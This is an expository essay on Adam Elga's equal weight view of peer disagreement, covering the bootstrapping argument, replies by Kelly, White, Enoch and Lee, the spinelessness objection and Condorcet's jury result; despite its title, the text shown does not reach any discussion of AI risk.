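# Adam Elga's equal weight view of peer disagreement, and what it implies for disputes about AI risk

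## What the equal weight view says

The equal weight view is a position in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. It holds that if you learn that someone whose judgment you rate as highly as your own has come to the opposite conclusion, you should think it just as likely that they are right as that you are. The view doesn't allow you to favor your own conclusion because it is yours, or even because it is in fact correct. Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton University, named the view and defended it in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007).

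Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, finds the idea behind the equal weight view in the ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus and the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick held that if he had no more reason to suspect error in another mind than in his own, comparing the two judgments should bring him to "a state of neutrality". Kelly thinks Sidgwick was wrong, but Elga largely agrees with him and adds a formula that also covers people whose judgment you rate above or below your own.

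### Deferring to a weather forecaster

Elga asks how much another person's opinion should guide yours. He uses "advisor" for anyone whose opinion might guide yours, including your past or future self.

An exact answer requires a measure of opinion. Your credence in a claim is how probable you think it is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A conditional credence is how probable you think one claim is, supposing another is true. It equals your credence that both claims are true divided by your credence in the supposed claim. If your credence is 0.5 that tomorrow will be cloudy and 0.3 that it will be both cloudy and rainy, then your credence in rain given clouds is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. If you then wake up, see clouds and learn nothing else, your credence in rain should become 0.6. Philosophers call this way of changing your mind conditionalization, and Bayesians are those who take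 it as the standard for rational belief.

Elga starts with the easiest case, complete deference. He trusts his local weather forecaster entirely about the weather, so on the supposition that her credence in rain is 0.6, his is 0.6 too. In his terms he treats her as an expert. If P stands for your credences and P′ for the credences an advisor may turn out to have, you treat the advisor as an expert when, for any claim H,

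P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H).

Treating the forecaster this way means trusting her information, since she knows everything about the weather that you know and more. It also means trusting her judgment, the way she gets from information to opinions. The two can come apart. A drunk forecaster may have all the data and make nonsense of it. A sober one may reason perfectly and still not know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. If her credence in rain is 0.05 and you have been seeding, you shouldn't copy her number. You should adopt the credence she would have if someone told her about the seeding. An advisor whose judgment you trust completely, but whose information you may need to top up, is what Elga calls a guru:

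P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is whatever you know and she doesn't.

Hardly anyone deserves to be a guru, someone whose opinion you would commit in advance to adopting, whatever it turned out to be. If the forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that she had gone mad. Nearly all real cases therefore involve partial trust, which Elga divides into two questions: how good an advisor's judgment is, and how to respond to her opinion once you have rated her judgment. He answers only the second. He leaves aside how to rate dentists, math professors and gossipy neighbors, which he calls "a huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter". Two people can therefore both follow his view and still respond quite differently to the same advisor, because they rated her differently to begin with.

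### Who counts as a peer

The equal weight view gets its name from the case in which you rate the advisor as your equal. Such a person is usually called an "epistemic peer", a term that Elga and Kelly both take from the philosopher Gary Gutting but use differently. Gutting's peers are alike in intelligence, perspicacity, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Kelly also requires peers to be alike in such virtues, including freedom from bias, and adds that they must be equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on the question.

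Elga defines a peer without the list of qualities. You count a friend as a peer about a claim if you think that, if you disagreed about it, each of you would be equally likely to be mistaken. He defends this unusual definition only briefly. Even if you consider your friend brilliant, honest, careful and well informed, it would be odd to call her your peer on a claim if you think she would probably be the one mistaken in a disagreement about it.

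Elga's definition also counts as peers some people whom the lists would exclude. Gardiner, in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, gives the example of a mathematical savant and an ordinary undergraduate with a calculator, who share neither skill nor training but may still be equally likely to get a sum right. Sherman (2015), in *Unconfirmed Peers and Spinelessness*, argues that this makes Elga's definition the right one for the debate, because hardly anyone would have a peer on a complicated matter if peers needed the same evidence. Many people do have different evidence that is about as good.

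Elga uses "peer" to mean someone you count as a peer, whether or not they really are one. He does this because evidence about people can mislead. You might reasonably take a wise advisor for a fool, and you can only go by the assessment you have.

Elga's definition of a peer depends on how likely you think the other person is to be right if the two of you disagree, which can differ from how reliable you think she is in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives an example. You are very confident that global warming is happening. You think Taylor, who knows the basic facts about as well as you do, is just as likely as you to judge the matter correctly, so you expect her to agree. But you also think that if she denied it, the chance that you were right and she was wrong would be over 95 percent. Elga adds a restriction, though, because the 95 percent here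 comes from your having already made up your mind about global warming.

### The exact statement

The restriction is in the word "prior". In its refined form, the equal weight view is this: when you learn that an advisor disagrees with you, your credence that you are right should equal your prior credence that you would be right, conditional on what you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. As a formula,

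new credence (I am right) = prior credence (I am right | we disagree, in circumstances C).

"Prior" means before you have thought the disputed issue through and learned what the advisor thinks about it. This can often be an actual earlier time, but you may have worked out your position years before you met the advisor, when you had no opinion of her. Elga therefore lets "prior" mean "setting aside". If you know Jennifer Lopez both from the tabloids and from meeting her, you can say how far you would trust her setting aside the tabloids, even if there was never a time when you had met her and read none. In the same way, you can set aside your reasoning about the disputed issue, keep everything else you know about the advisor, and ask which of you would probably be right.

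The circumstances are facts about how you and your friend reached your answers. For a disagreement over a multiplication problem, Elga's examples include how much scratch paper each of you had, how much coffee each had drunk, how confident each felt, and whether the problem involves carrying many 1s, which matters if your friend tends to forget to carry them.

The list of circumstances can't include a step-by-step record of your calculation. To judge how likely you are to be right given those exact steps, you would have to check them, which means redoing the disputed sum. Elga therefore wants the circumstances described just coarsely enough that you can judge the odds without reopening the dispute. He concedes that without this limit, his view would amount to conditionalizing on everything you have learned, which every Bayesian already accepts.

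Elga wrote his main statement of the view for disputes in which each person simply accepts or rejects a claim. A more general version in his notes replaces "I am right" with the claim itself, so it also applies when the advisor agrees with you or suspends judgment.

### Hot weather and a restaurant bill

Suppose you think your friend is generally as likely as you are to be right when you disagree, but you know that she, unlike you, can't think straight in the heat. Before either of you considers a question, you are 80 percent confident that if you disagree about it on a hot day, she will be the one who is wrong. If the day turns out to be hot and you do disagree, you should be 80 percent confident that she is wrong. You shouldn't use the 50 percent that her overall record would give, because you know that the day is hot.

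Elga takes a harder test from a draft by the philosopher David Christensen. You and a friend each work out in your head how to split the bill for a modest dinner. You calculate that each share is $28, and she calculates $280. It would be ridiculous to give the two answers equal credence, but the equal weight view may seem to require it because you have always been equally good at this.

Elga replies that the circumstances of the disagreement include the fact that her answer strikes you as insane. Before doing the sums, you thought that if the two of you disagreed, you were equally likely to be right. But you would surely have said that she was much more likely to be wrong if you had also supposed that her answer would strike you as obviously crazy. So you may keep your answer of $28.

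This may seem like cheating, since the answer seems crazy only because of your own view of the bill. Christensen responds to this worry in the published paper, *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), using different figures. If one diner gets $43 and the other $45, and their records are equal, he thinks each should give the two answers roughly equal credence. If the friend says $450, which is more than the whole table owes, he thinks the other diner need hardly change their view, because checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not done it. You could know that this check is more reliable before any bill arrived.

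Elga then changes the story so that you find out your friend considers your $28 as insane as you consider her $280. Perhaps the two of you have had many such standoffs, and each has had to admit being wrong about half the time. In that case, your prior odds of being right in this kind of disagreement are even, and you should think she is as likely to be right as you are. This verdict probably sounds strange because few real friends have a history like that, but given the history, it is hard to see what would justify more confidence in your own answer.

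The formula also applies to people who are not your peers. It gives both opinions equal weight only if you previously thought that you and the other person were equally likely to be right. If your prior credence that you would be right in a dispute with your dentist about a tooth was 0.1, then your credence that you are right should be 0.1 when the dispute comes. The dentist is what Elga calls an epistemic superior. With an inferior, your prior credence that you would be right is above 0.5, and the disagreement can even make you more confident. If you were 0.9 sure of a claim and 0.95 sure that you would be right in any dispute with an inferior about it, her disagreement should raise your confidence in the claim to 0.95.

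### Why equal weight is hard to turn into arithmetic

Elga denies that the equal weight view is, in general, a rule for splitting the difference, though many philosophers read it that way. Under such a rule, if your credence is 0.7 and a peer's is 0.3, both of you should move to 0.5. Elga's reason is that you may count someone as a peer about arithmetic but as less than a peer about euthanasia, so you can't just average all your credences with all of hers.

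Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, finds the denial too weak because it limits the topics on which you average but gives no other method for the topics on which you do count the person as a peer. Wilson also objects that nothing is equal about Elga's formula taken alone. Someone whose prior credences amount to "whenever I disagree with Agnes, I am right" satisfies it by ignoring Agnes forever. Wilson is correct that all the equality comes from the definition of a peer, but the formula still bars you from downgrading Agnes on the basis of the reasoning she disputes. Wilson mentions the coarseness limit only in a note and sets it aside.

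If the view does mean averaging, it runs into trouble with conditionalization. Suppose that A and B count each other as peers about two claims, E and H, and have these credences:

| | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| H, given E | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| E and H both true | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

If they average and then learn that E is true, their credence in H becomes 0.37 / 0.5, or 0.74. If they learn E first, A's credence in H becomes 0.9 and B's becomes 0.1, which average to 0.5. They have learned the same things in both cases, but averaging first gives A's opinion about H four times the weight of B's, in proportion to the credence each had given to E. Averaging last gives their opinions equal weight, even though A had given E more credence.

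Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, work through a similar case in which the two orders give 0.5909 and 0.5105. More oddly, both people in their example start out thinking that one claim, p, counts slightly against another, q. After averaging, both think that p counts in favor of q, though neither has offered the other any reason to change on that point. Averaging only where the two are peers doesn't help either. A person's credences in the four possible combinations of p and q must add up to 1, but if the pair average on only two of the combinations, the first person's credences add up to 1.25.

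Jehle and Fitelson then try looser rules, on which peers need only come close to the midpoint. These rules can be made consistent with Bayesian principles if they allow a large enough gap. In their example, some credence has to miss the midpoint by more than 1/16, and in other examples by more than 0.1. No such rule can always both bring the peers to the same credence and move them by the same amount, so defenders of equal weight also have to choose between the two. Using a different kind of average doesn't solve the problem either. Shogenji showed in *My way or her way* that blended credences must be arithmetic means to obey the laws of probability, and geometric means to fit with conditionalization.

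Wilson illustrates the point about order with a coin that is either fair or certain to land heads. One peer's credence that it is biased is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2. If they average and then see it land heads, they finish at 0.667; if they see the heads first, they finish at 0.611. Wilson asks what they should do if they learn of the toss and the disagreement at the same moment, and the averaging rule does not settle this. Weber (2021), in *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition*, thinks that order can matter for a good reason, because two detectives who confer after hearing a new witness also learn how the other reads that witness. That may be true of detectives, but Wilson's peers agree completely about what heads would show, and their final credence still depends on the order.

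The order in which you hear your advisors also causes a problem, even without a coin toss or other outside evidence. In Gardiner's example, Anna gives 0.5 to the claim that the local cinema is showing *The Hobbit*. She averages her credence with Beccy's, which is 0.1, then averages the result with Claire's, which is 0.9, and ends at 0.6. If she had met Claire first, she would have ended at 0.4, because this method gives the last opinion the most weight. Anna could average all three original opinions together and get 0.5, but then she has to remember everyone's starting credence, including her own, and find out whether Beccy and Claire had already consulted other people.

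All of these results are about averaging, and Elga's formula need not produce an average. Conditionalizing on two pieces of information gives the same answer in either order, and Jehle and Fitelson grant in a note that Elga's kind of update would pass their test if it is a form of conditionalization. Suppose that in Wilson's coin example your prior credence in the bias, conditional on your arriving at 0.8 and your peer at 0.2, was 0.5. After the disagreement and one toss of heads, your credence is 0.667, whichever came first.

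The cost is that you need such a conditional credence for every split of opinion you might meet. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, accept conditionalization as the correct standard but think it asks too much of real people, and they propose a shortcut that multiplies credences instead of averaging them. If yours is p and your peer's is q, both of you move to

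pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Anna now finishes at 0.5 whichever friend she meets first. The shortcut also raises people's confidence when they agree, so two people who are each at 0.7 both rise to about 0.84. That makes sense if they have different evidence, and Easwaran and colleagues do not assume that peers share evidence. If two friends have read the same restaurant bill, the simple version of the formula would count the same evidence twice.

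## The bootstrapping argument and the replies to it

When you and a peer disagree, each answer seems right to the person who gave it. Anyone who thinks you may still favor your own answer has to say what breaks this symmetry. Elga defends the equal weight view by attacking two proposals for what breaks it.

On the extra weight view, you may favor your answer because it is yours. When a peer disagrees, you should move toward her answer, but less than halfway, so you should still think you are more likely to be right than she is. Since she may do the same, two peers can each reasonably conclude that the other is probably wrong.

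On the right-reasons view, which Elga takes from Kelly's essay *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, you may favor your answer if you in fact judged the evidence correctly. Suppose the evidence strongly supports a claim, and you see this but your peer doesn't. You may then keep your conclusion, and she should switch to it. In the strictest form of the view, you don't have to change your confidence at all. In a milder form, you must move a little toward her opinion, but less than halfway.

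### The horse races

Elga asks you to imagine that you and a friend watch a series of two-horse races and each decide privately which horse won.

1. Before the races, you count your friend as a peer.
2. Suppose that whenever you disagree, you may be 70 percent confident that you are right.
3. You compare notes after many races and find many disagreements. Nobody tells you which horses really won.
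4. Given step 2, you should now be very confident that you were right more often than she was, and so that you are the better judge.
5. That is absurd. You have learned only that the two of you often disagree, which is no evidence that she made most of the mistakes.
6. So the supposition in step 2 is false.

The argument works against any figure above 50 percent. Elga adds that a similar argument rules out lower figures, which would let you become confident that you were the worse judge, so only 50 percent remains.

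Elga gives no numbers for step 4, but we can calculate them if the cases are independent, meaning that being right about one race makes you no more likely to be right about another. After 10 disagreements, you would be about 85 percent confident that you had been right in more than half of them. After 100, you would be over 99.99 percent confident. A smaller advantage only slows this down. At 55 percent per race, you would pass 99.9 percent after 1,000 disagreements. At 50 percent, you would think you and your friend equally likely to be ahead, however long the series.

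The cases might not be independent. Suppose you think the same one of you is right every time you disagree, and you are 70 percent sure it is you. Another hundred races would leave you at 70 percent. But you started at 50 percent, and you still haven't learned the result of any race. So Elga thinks the absurdity is already there after one disagreement, and uses the long series only to make it easier to see.

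Elga compares the argument with a well-known objection to reliabilism, the theory that a reliable method can give you knowledge even if you don't know that the method is reliable. If your color vision is reliable and you look at a red wall, then according to reliabilism you can come to know that the wall is red. Since the wall also looked red to you, you can conclude that your vision worked properly this time. After looking at enough walls, you can conclude that your vision is reliable, although you have only checked it against itself. Jonathan Vogel called this "bootstrapping", and Stewart Cohen called what it produces "easy knowledge". Someone who concludes after the races that she is a better judge than her friend does something similar, because she has only checked her friend's answers against her own.

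Defenders of the right-reasons view can say that they let only the better judge bootstrap in this way. Elga thinks this is absurd even for the better judge. You may have judged the races much more accurately than your friend, but comparing your answers with hers gives you no evidence that you did.

### Why the argument needs independence

Step 5 is less obvious than it looks, because you might object that you have evidence against your friend, since you saw Horse A win and she said it was Horse B. If you may use what you saw, every disagreement counts against her. Elga excludes this by asking for "some antecedent reason" to think that you are the better judge. The argument therefore needs a general requirement that your reasons for discounting a peer's opinion be independent of the disputed reasoning. You may discount your friend's answer because she was drunk or had a pillar in front of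 her seat, but not because she picked the wrong horse, when your only reason for thinking so is the judgment she disputes.

Christensen calls this requirement Independence. According to Kelly's *Online Papers* page, Christensen thinks accepting or rejecting it is what divides "conciliationists" from their opponents. Conciliationists hold that a peer's disagreement should move you at least somewhat toward the peer's view.

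We have good reason to want some requirement of this kind. Suppose you add up a column of figures and get 412, then learn that your coffee contained a drug that ruins most people's arithmetic without their noticing. It would be silly to reason that the total is 412, that you got 412, and that the drug therefore can't have affected you. If that reasoning were legitimate, no warning about your own thinking could lower your confidence in it.

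Philosophers have nevertheless been mostly hostile to conciliatory views, as Justin (2025) notes in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, which defends such views. Thomas Kelly's criticism is the most useful here because he replies directly to the bootstrapping argument.

### Kelly's Total Evidence View

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), agrees that Elga's argument refutes the extra weight view. On that view, you and your friend could each treat the same disagreements as evidence that you are the better judge, and even the worse judge could reasonably do this. But Kelly doesn't accept step 2 either. He thinks no single percentage applies to every disagreement with a peer, because how confident you should be depends partly on what the evidence supports in each case.

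Kelly calls his alternative the Total Evidence View. After you and a peer share your opinions, you still have the original evidence about the question, which he calls first-order evidence. You also know how each of you responded to it, which is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about what the original evidence shows. Kelly thinks a reasonable opinion has to take account of both.

Suppose the original evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. You have judged the evidence correctly and are at 0.2, but your peer has misjudged it and is at 0.8. Kelly takes the equal weight view to mean that both of you should move to 0.5. On his own view, you should both end up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, so your peer has to move further than you do.

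Kelly uses the example of a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture to explain why you should change your confidence at all when a peer disagrees. The proof is sound and she knows it, but one colleague after another examines it independently and declares it unsound. Eventually, it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain. If the whole profession's verdict should lower her confidence, then the first colleague's verdict should lower it a little. This later view is mildly conciliatory and departs from Kelly's earlier essay, where he doubted that a peer's opinion should make this kind of difference once you have all the peer's evidence.

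Kelly gives no general rule for how much the opinions of peers should count. In the restaurant case, he thinks you can dismiss your friend's answer of $450 because what you know about the bill far outweighs it. The opinions of a very large number of peers can outweigh almost any original evidence, but only if the peers judged the question independently. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. A student who simply adopted a teacher's view adds no evidence beyond what the teacher's view already provides.

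### Does equal weight ignore the evidence?

Kelly's main objection is that on the equal weight view, the original evidence stops mattering once people have formed opinions about it. A stranger who knows only that one competent person assigns a claim a probability of 0.2 and another assigns it 0.8 can't do better than 0.5. Kelly finds it mysterious that you, who have studied and understood the evidence, should also end up at 0.5.

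He supports the point with an example in which you, your peers and a machine you have built all predict rain correctly 70 percent of the time. A peer's forecast is evidence only because it tends to match the weather, and the machine's output is evidence for the same reason. He asks why your peers' opinions should be able to override the machine's output but not the other way round.

A defender of equal weight can answer that the original evidence has already had its effect, because it shaped both opinions. If you count it again on your side, you assume that you read it correctly, which is what you and your peer disagree about. Output from the machine that neither of you had seen would be new evidence, and you should both take account of it. I think this is a good answer to the puzzle about the machine, but it depends on the independence requirement, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects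 that.

Another of Kelly's cases is harder to answer. Two peers have evidence that supports a credence of only 0.3, but both misread it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They average their credences and settle on 0.8. The equal weight view seems to make 0.8 reasonable, though neither has given the other a good reason for it. Kelly, who credits the objection to Aaron Bronfman, says this is its own kind of bootstrapping.

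You could reply that averaging is necessary for a reasonable opinion but not enough, since each person must also have read the evidence correctly before averaging. Kelly points out that this has an odd result. If one peer read the evidence correctly, the other misread it, and they average to 0.5, they now have the same evidence and the same credence, yet only one of them is reasonable. Elga's own formula need not involve averaging, but it doesn't remove the difficulty either, because two peers who both lean toward a claim will usually have given each other some reason to believe it. Defenders of equal weight probably have to accept that people can respond correctly to each other's opinions and still share a mistake about the evidence.

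### May the better judge draw the conclusion?

Kelly agrees with Elga that you should suspend judgment about a horse race if Horse A looked ahead to you and Horse B looked ahead to your friend. Each person's evidence is how the race looked to them. Together, the two impressions favor neither horse, so the Total Evidence View also implies that you should suspend judgment. Kelly says the same about two people who add up a list of numbers in their heads, get different totals and can no longer remember the numbers.

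Elga extends the argument to people who share a body of evidence and can discuss it, writing that "the same goes for other sorts of disagreements". Kelly rejects this extension. Suppose you and a friend disagree about many questions, and in the vast majority of cases your position is better supported. You see this because you understand the evidence better than she does. Kelly thinks that, after watching her misjudge the evidence repeatedly, you may gradually conclude that you are the better judge, and he sees nothing absurd about this.

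To defend this, Kelly denies that your position and your friend's are symmetrical. If you recognize that the evidence supports a claim, you are justified in believing that it does. Your friend thinks the evidence supports the opposite claim, but she can't recognize that it does, because it doesn't. Kelly concludes that you usually have better grounds for trusting your reading than she has for trusting hers, even if you both feel equally sure.

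But Kelly also says that you should be less confident in a calculation done late at night than in the same calculation done in the morning, even if you made no mistake either time. So he agrees that correct reasoning can't fully cancel a reason to doubt it. A defender of equal weight will ask why correct reasoning should even partly cancel the doubt raised by a peer's disagreement. Even a small effect in each disagreement would add up. If reading the evidence correctly entitled you to 60 percent confidence that you were right in each of 100 independent disagreements, you would end up about 97 percent confident that you had been right in most of them.

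Kelly would accept that result for the better judge, and he thinks Elga's view makes it too hard to change your mind about people. He imagines a seminar in which a classmate impresses you at the first meeting, so you count him as a peer. In later meetings you often disagree, his arguments seem flimsy, and he answers objections weakly. By the end of term you no longer consider him a peer, and Kelly thinks this could be perfectly reasonable.

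I find the example convincing, but it involves more than disagreement. You can often tell that someone has contradicted himself, misdescribed a text or failed to answer a question without first deciding who is right about the main issue. Under Elga's argument, you can count these failings against him. A test of the independence requirement would need a classmate without them, who argues competently for conclusions you consider mistaken. It is much less clear that you should demote him. Kelly admits that seeing through a bad argument can feel just like being too dogmatic to appreciate a good one.

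Kelly also suspects that Elga's rule makes the order in which you learn things matter. If you first learn about a friend's many moral disagreements with you, you may never count her as a peer. If you first learn about your many agreements, you count her as one, and the disagreements that emerge later can't change this, even though you end up knowing the same things about her either way. But "prior" in Elga's formula doesn't have to mean "earlier", so if you set aside the same disputed reasoning in both cases, the order shouldn't matter.

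Kelly offers an explanation of why people find Elga's argument so persuasive. If you told your friend, "The evidence supports me, so I am the better judge," she would be unimpressed, and you should expect that. It is easy to infer from her reaction that you have no good evidence of being the better judge. Kelly replies that evidence can be good even when it can't persuade a reasonable opponent. That is surely right, but the drugged coffee case involves no opponent, and you still can't use the sum to show that your arithmetic is sound.

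### Are you a thermometer?

The equal weight view can seem obvious if you think of people as measuring instruments. If your thermometer reads 68 degrees and your friend's equally reliable one reads 72, you would be foolish to believe yours just because it is yours. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether you should think about your own judgment this way, as an outsider would. If you should, he says, it seems you can't reasonably trust your convictions over someone else's unless you have "antecedent reason" to think yourself more likely to be right, which is the same requirement Elga sets.

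White uses probability to suggest that if we treat ourselves as thermometers, our predicament may be less bad than it seems. A simple calculation, not his, shows one way this could be true. Suppose you and your friend each judge claims correctly 80 percent of the time, and your errors are independent. If you disagree about a claim, your judgments cancel out and leave you with the probability it had before either of you thought about it, whether that was 50 percent or 90 percent. Elga can accept this, because the starting probability didn't come from the disputed reasoning. If a third person, just as reliable and independent, then agrees with you about a claim that started at 50 percent, your credence rises to 80 percent.

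Kelly objects to comparing peers to thermometers whose workings are hidden, because peers who have discussed their evidence can examine the reasoning behind each other's conclusions. But you and your friend have both done this, and each of you thinks the other made the mistake. If you have no independent reason to trust your assessment of the reasoning more than hers, you still have no independent reason to favor your own conclusion.

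In *Not Just a Truthometer*, Enoch (2010) rejects the comparison more thoroughly, arguing that we can't and shouldn't treat ourselves as "truthometers", "merely devices with a certain probability of tracking the truth", and that this picture is the main motive for the equal weight view. In *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, Lee illustrates the reasoning with an example in which Lee and a friend, Solomon, disagree about which brand of chocolate a café used in its mousse. To decide how far to trust Solomon, Lee has to rely on Lee's own beliefs, including beliefs about how often Solomon has been right about chocolate. Those beliefs now include the belief that Solomon is wrong about the mousse, so unless Lee has some special reason for self-doubt, such as being drunk, the disagreement is evidence that Solomon is less reliable.

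You might object that Solomon can say the same about Lee. Enoch answers that Lee demotes Solomon because Solomon denies it is the first brand when it *is* the first brand, not because their beliefs differ. A difference in belief would count equally against both of them, but from Lee's point of view, only Solomon has made a mistake. Enoch admits that this begs the question, but thinks we have to beg the question somewhere to avoid skepticism about everything.

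Lee isn't persuaded by Enoch's argument. Lee knows from experience that their own judgments about chocolate are sometimes wrong, had already concluded that Solomon's are wrong no more often, and can see that Solomon thinks Lee is mistaken. Lee can recognize all of this from the first-person point of view. Lee therefore thinks the argument could justify extra self-trust only for someone who didn't recognize their own fallibility or couldn't see that the other person thought them wrong, and hardly anyone is in that position.

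Lee's reply seems right to me. You have to use your own judgment to decide whom to trust, but you can use it to conclude that someone else is as good as you, or better, as people do when they defer to a dentist. Lee also notices that on Enoch's account, finding that Solomon is right can show that he is as reliable as Lee, but never more reliable. That is what you would expect if Lee is checking Solomon's answers against Lee's own, like the person who checks her color vision by looking at walls.

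The independence requirement is the premise still in dispute. Enoch rejects it because he thinks you can't step back from your own beliefs when you assess other people. Kelly rejects it because he thinks that understanding the evidence correctly gives you a reason to trust yourself, one that your mistaken peer lacks. Elga's argument is strongest when you and your peer have only your conflicting impressions to go on, as in the horse race example. It is weaker when you can examine the same evidence together, because Kelly can then at least say what the better judge has that the other person doesn't.

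## Whether the view forces agnosticism or defeats itself

The bootstrapping argument concerns one friend at a time. But most people have many well-informed friends who disagree about many things, and for them the equal weight view seems to have alarming results. Elga raises two of these as objections to his view before he defends it.

He calls the first "spinelessness". On any tricky question, the people you count as peers will hold a range of positions, especially if they are philosophers. If ten people hold ten different positions and you give each the same weight, you should think each is probably wrong, including your own. You would have to suspend judgment on that question and on almost every other controversial question in politics, philosophy and science.

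The second problem is a lack of self-trust. If you have 99 peers on a question, your own careful assessment seems to count for only 1/100 of your final opinion, so you might as well poll your peers instead of thinking the question through.

### Ann and Beth

Elga answers the charge of spinelessness by arguing that you have fewer peers than you think. Suppose you and a friend get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922. You can judge how good she is at arithmetic from her training and past results, without relying on any opinion about this multiplication. So you can count her as a peer, and you should then give her answer the same weight as your own.

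Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, and they disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Ann may think Beth is thoughtful, honest and well informed, but she also thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions they have discussed, such as whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, these other disagreements lead her to expect that Beth will be wrong about abortion too. So she doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion and needn't give her view equal weight. If Ann thinks Beth is wrong often enough, Beth's disagreement should even make Ann more confident in her own view.

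When you and a clever friend with opposite politics are about to consider a political claim that is new to you both, you probably already expect that if you disagree, she will be wrong. If you disagreed with a friend who shares your politics, you might think you were equally likely to be right, but the two of you will seldom disagree.

Elga addresses the worry that this is a policy of listening only to people who already agree with you. He says Ann should still hear Beth's arguments with an open mind. The equal weight view is about how far the disagreement itself should move her when she doesn't know Beth's reasons or finds them unconvincing. He adds that people don't adopt their opinions in complete packages. A friend who differs from you on a few linked questions may still be almost as likely as you to be right about a new one, in which case her disagreement should move you a good deal.

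That is a fair reply to the charge of closed-mindedness, but it has the odd result that a friend who disagrees with you about twenty moral questions may hardly change your views, while one who disagrees about a single question can change them a lot. Two groups with opposed outlooks could both follow Elga's formula perfectly and still dismiss each other.

### Treating the whole cluster as one dispute

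Elga next considers an objector who asks what entitles Ann to trust Beth's judgment less because of her opinions about souls and rights, since Ann and Beth disagree about those as well. The objector argues that Ann should treat abortion and everything linked to it as one large dispute, and set aside her reasoning about all of it. She would then have no reason to trust Beth's judgment less than her own, and would have to suspend judgment on all of these questions.

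This objection uses Elga's horse-race example against him, because Ann seems to be treating Beth's disagreement about souls, infants and rights as evidence that Beth is the worse judge.

Elga replies that once Ann has set aside so much, there is no fact of the matter about how reliable she thinks Beth is. In the Jennifer Lopez example, setting aside the tabloids was easy because they influenced your opinion of her by a fairly separate route. But if you had to set aside your beliefs that humans have bodies and that the Earth exists, there would be no answer to how confident you would be that Lopez dated Ben Affleck, or that Hollywood exists. Elga thinks Ann's position is similar, because the cluster includes a large part of her moral and political outlook. She may still admire Beth's mathematics, etiquette and film criticism, but to use them in judging Beth's reliability, she would need an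 opinion about whether those talents go with good judgment in ethics. Elga thinks that this opinion is part of the outlook she has set aside.

If Elga is right, Ann has no prior credence to put into the formula, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to suspend judgment. The horse races are different because you began with the definite opinion that your friend was as good a judge as you.

Elga concedes that shallower disagreements are different. If Ann and Beth share most of their politics and differ only about abortion and a few closely linked questions, Ann may well count Beth as a peer, or nearly one. If she does, she has to give Beth's opinion significant weight. He thinks only a small portion of disagreements about controversial issues are like this, though he offers no evidence. He also accepts that his view demands much more deference than most people show.

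The reply blocks the objection as stated, because a formula that gives no answer can't require agnosticism. But the formula can't permit confidence either, and Ann still has to decide what to believe. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, suggests that if you can't rate an opponent, you should treat them as a peer, since you have no reason to rank either of you higher. On that advice, Ann suspends judgment after all. Sherman defends a more lenient "Earn-a-Spine View", on which people who can't tell whether their opponents are peers may sometimes stay confident, if they can find justifiable reasons to think those opponents less credible. Elga's formula doesn't settle which of these views is right.

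Christensen's later work makes it harder for Ann to discount Beth's opinion. Under his 2009 version of the independence requirement, which Croce quotes, you must assess the other person's belief independently of "the reasoning behind one's own initial belief". If Ann's opinion about abortion rests on her views about souls and rights, those views are part of that reasoning. She can't use them against Beth, even if abortion is the only question under discussion.

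It is also doubtful that setting aside the disputed issues would leave Ann with no opinion of Beth. Two people who disagree about abortion usually agree about logic, most of the medical facts, and the badness of pain. Ann can notice whether Beth contradicts herself or ignores evidence without first deciding whether humans have souls. Her belief that careful people reason better than careless ones, including in ethics, hardly depends on her position on abortion. If that is enough for Ann to judge Beth's reliability, the equal weight view applies to the whole cluster of issues and may well require her to change her mind substantially. Elga's reply works best for people who agree on almost nothing, and the view gives those people no guidance. So the view does offer guidance in some disputes, but it probably threatens more political convictions than Elga allows.

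Some philosophers accept a good deal of agnosticism. Kornblith (2010), in the collection *Disagreement*, notes that mathematicians and scientists often reach consensus in time and philosophers don't, and concludes that philosophical beliefs held against the disagreement of peers are typically unjustified. In the same collection, Elgin argues that people can't believe or suspend judgment at will, so the better question is what they should accept. She thinks peers can both be rational to go on accepting conflicting claims when doing so is valuable enough.

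### Ninety-nine peers

Elga accepts that the equal weight view limits how much you can trust your own judgment. If 99 people you count as peers have independently reached a different answer from yours, their answers should far outweigh yours. For example, if you get one total for a sum and 99 people who are equally good at arithmetic all get another, you have almost certainly made a mistake.

He bases this on a result usually credited to the French mathematician Condorcet. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right about a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member. This advantage grows with the size of the group. If each of 99 people is right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

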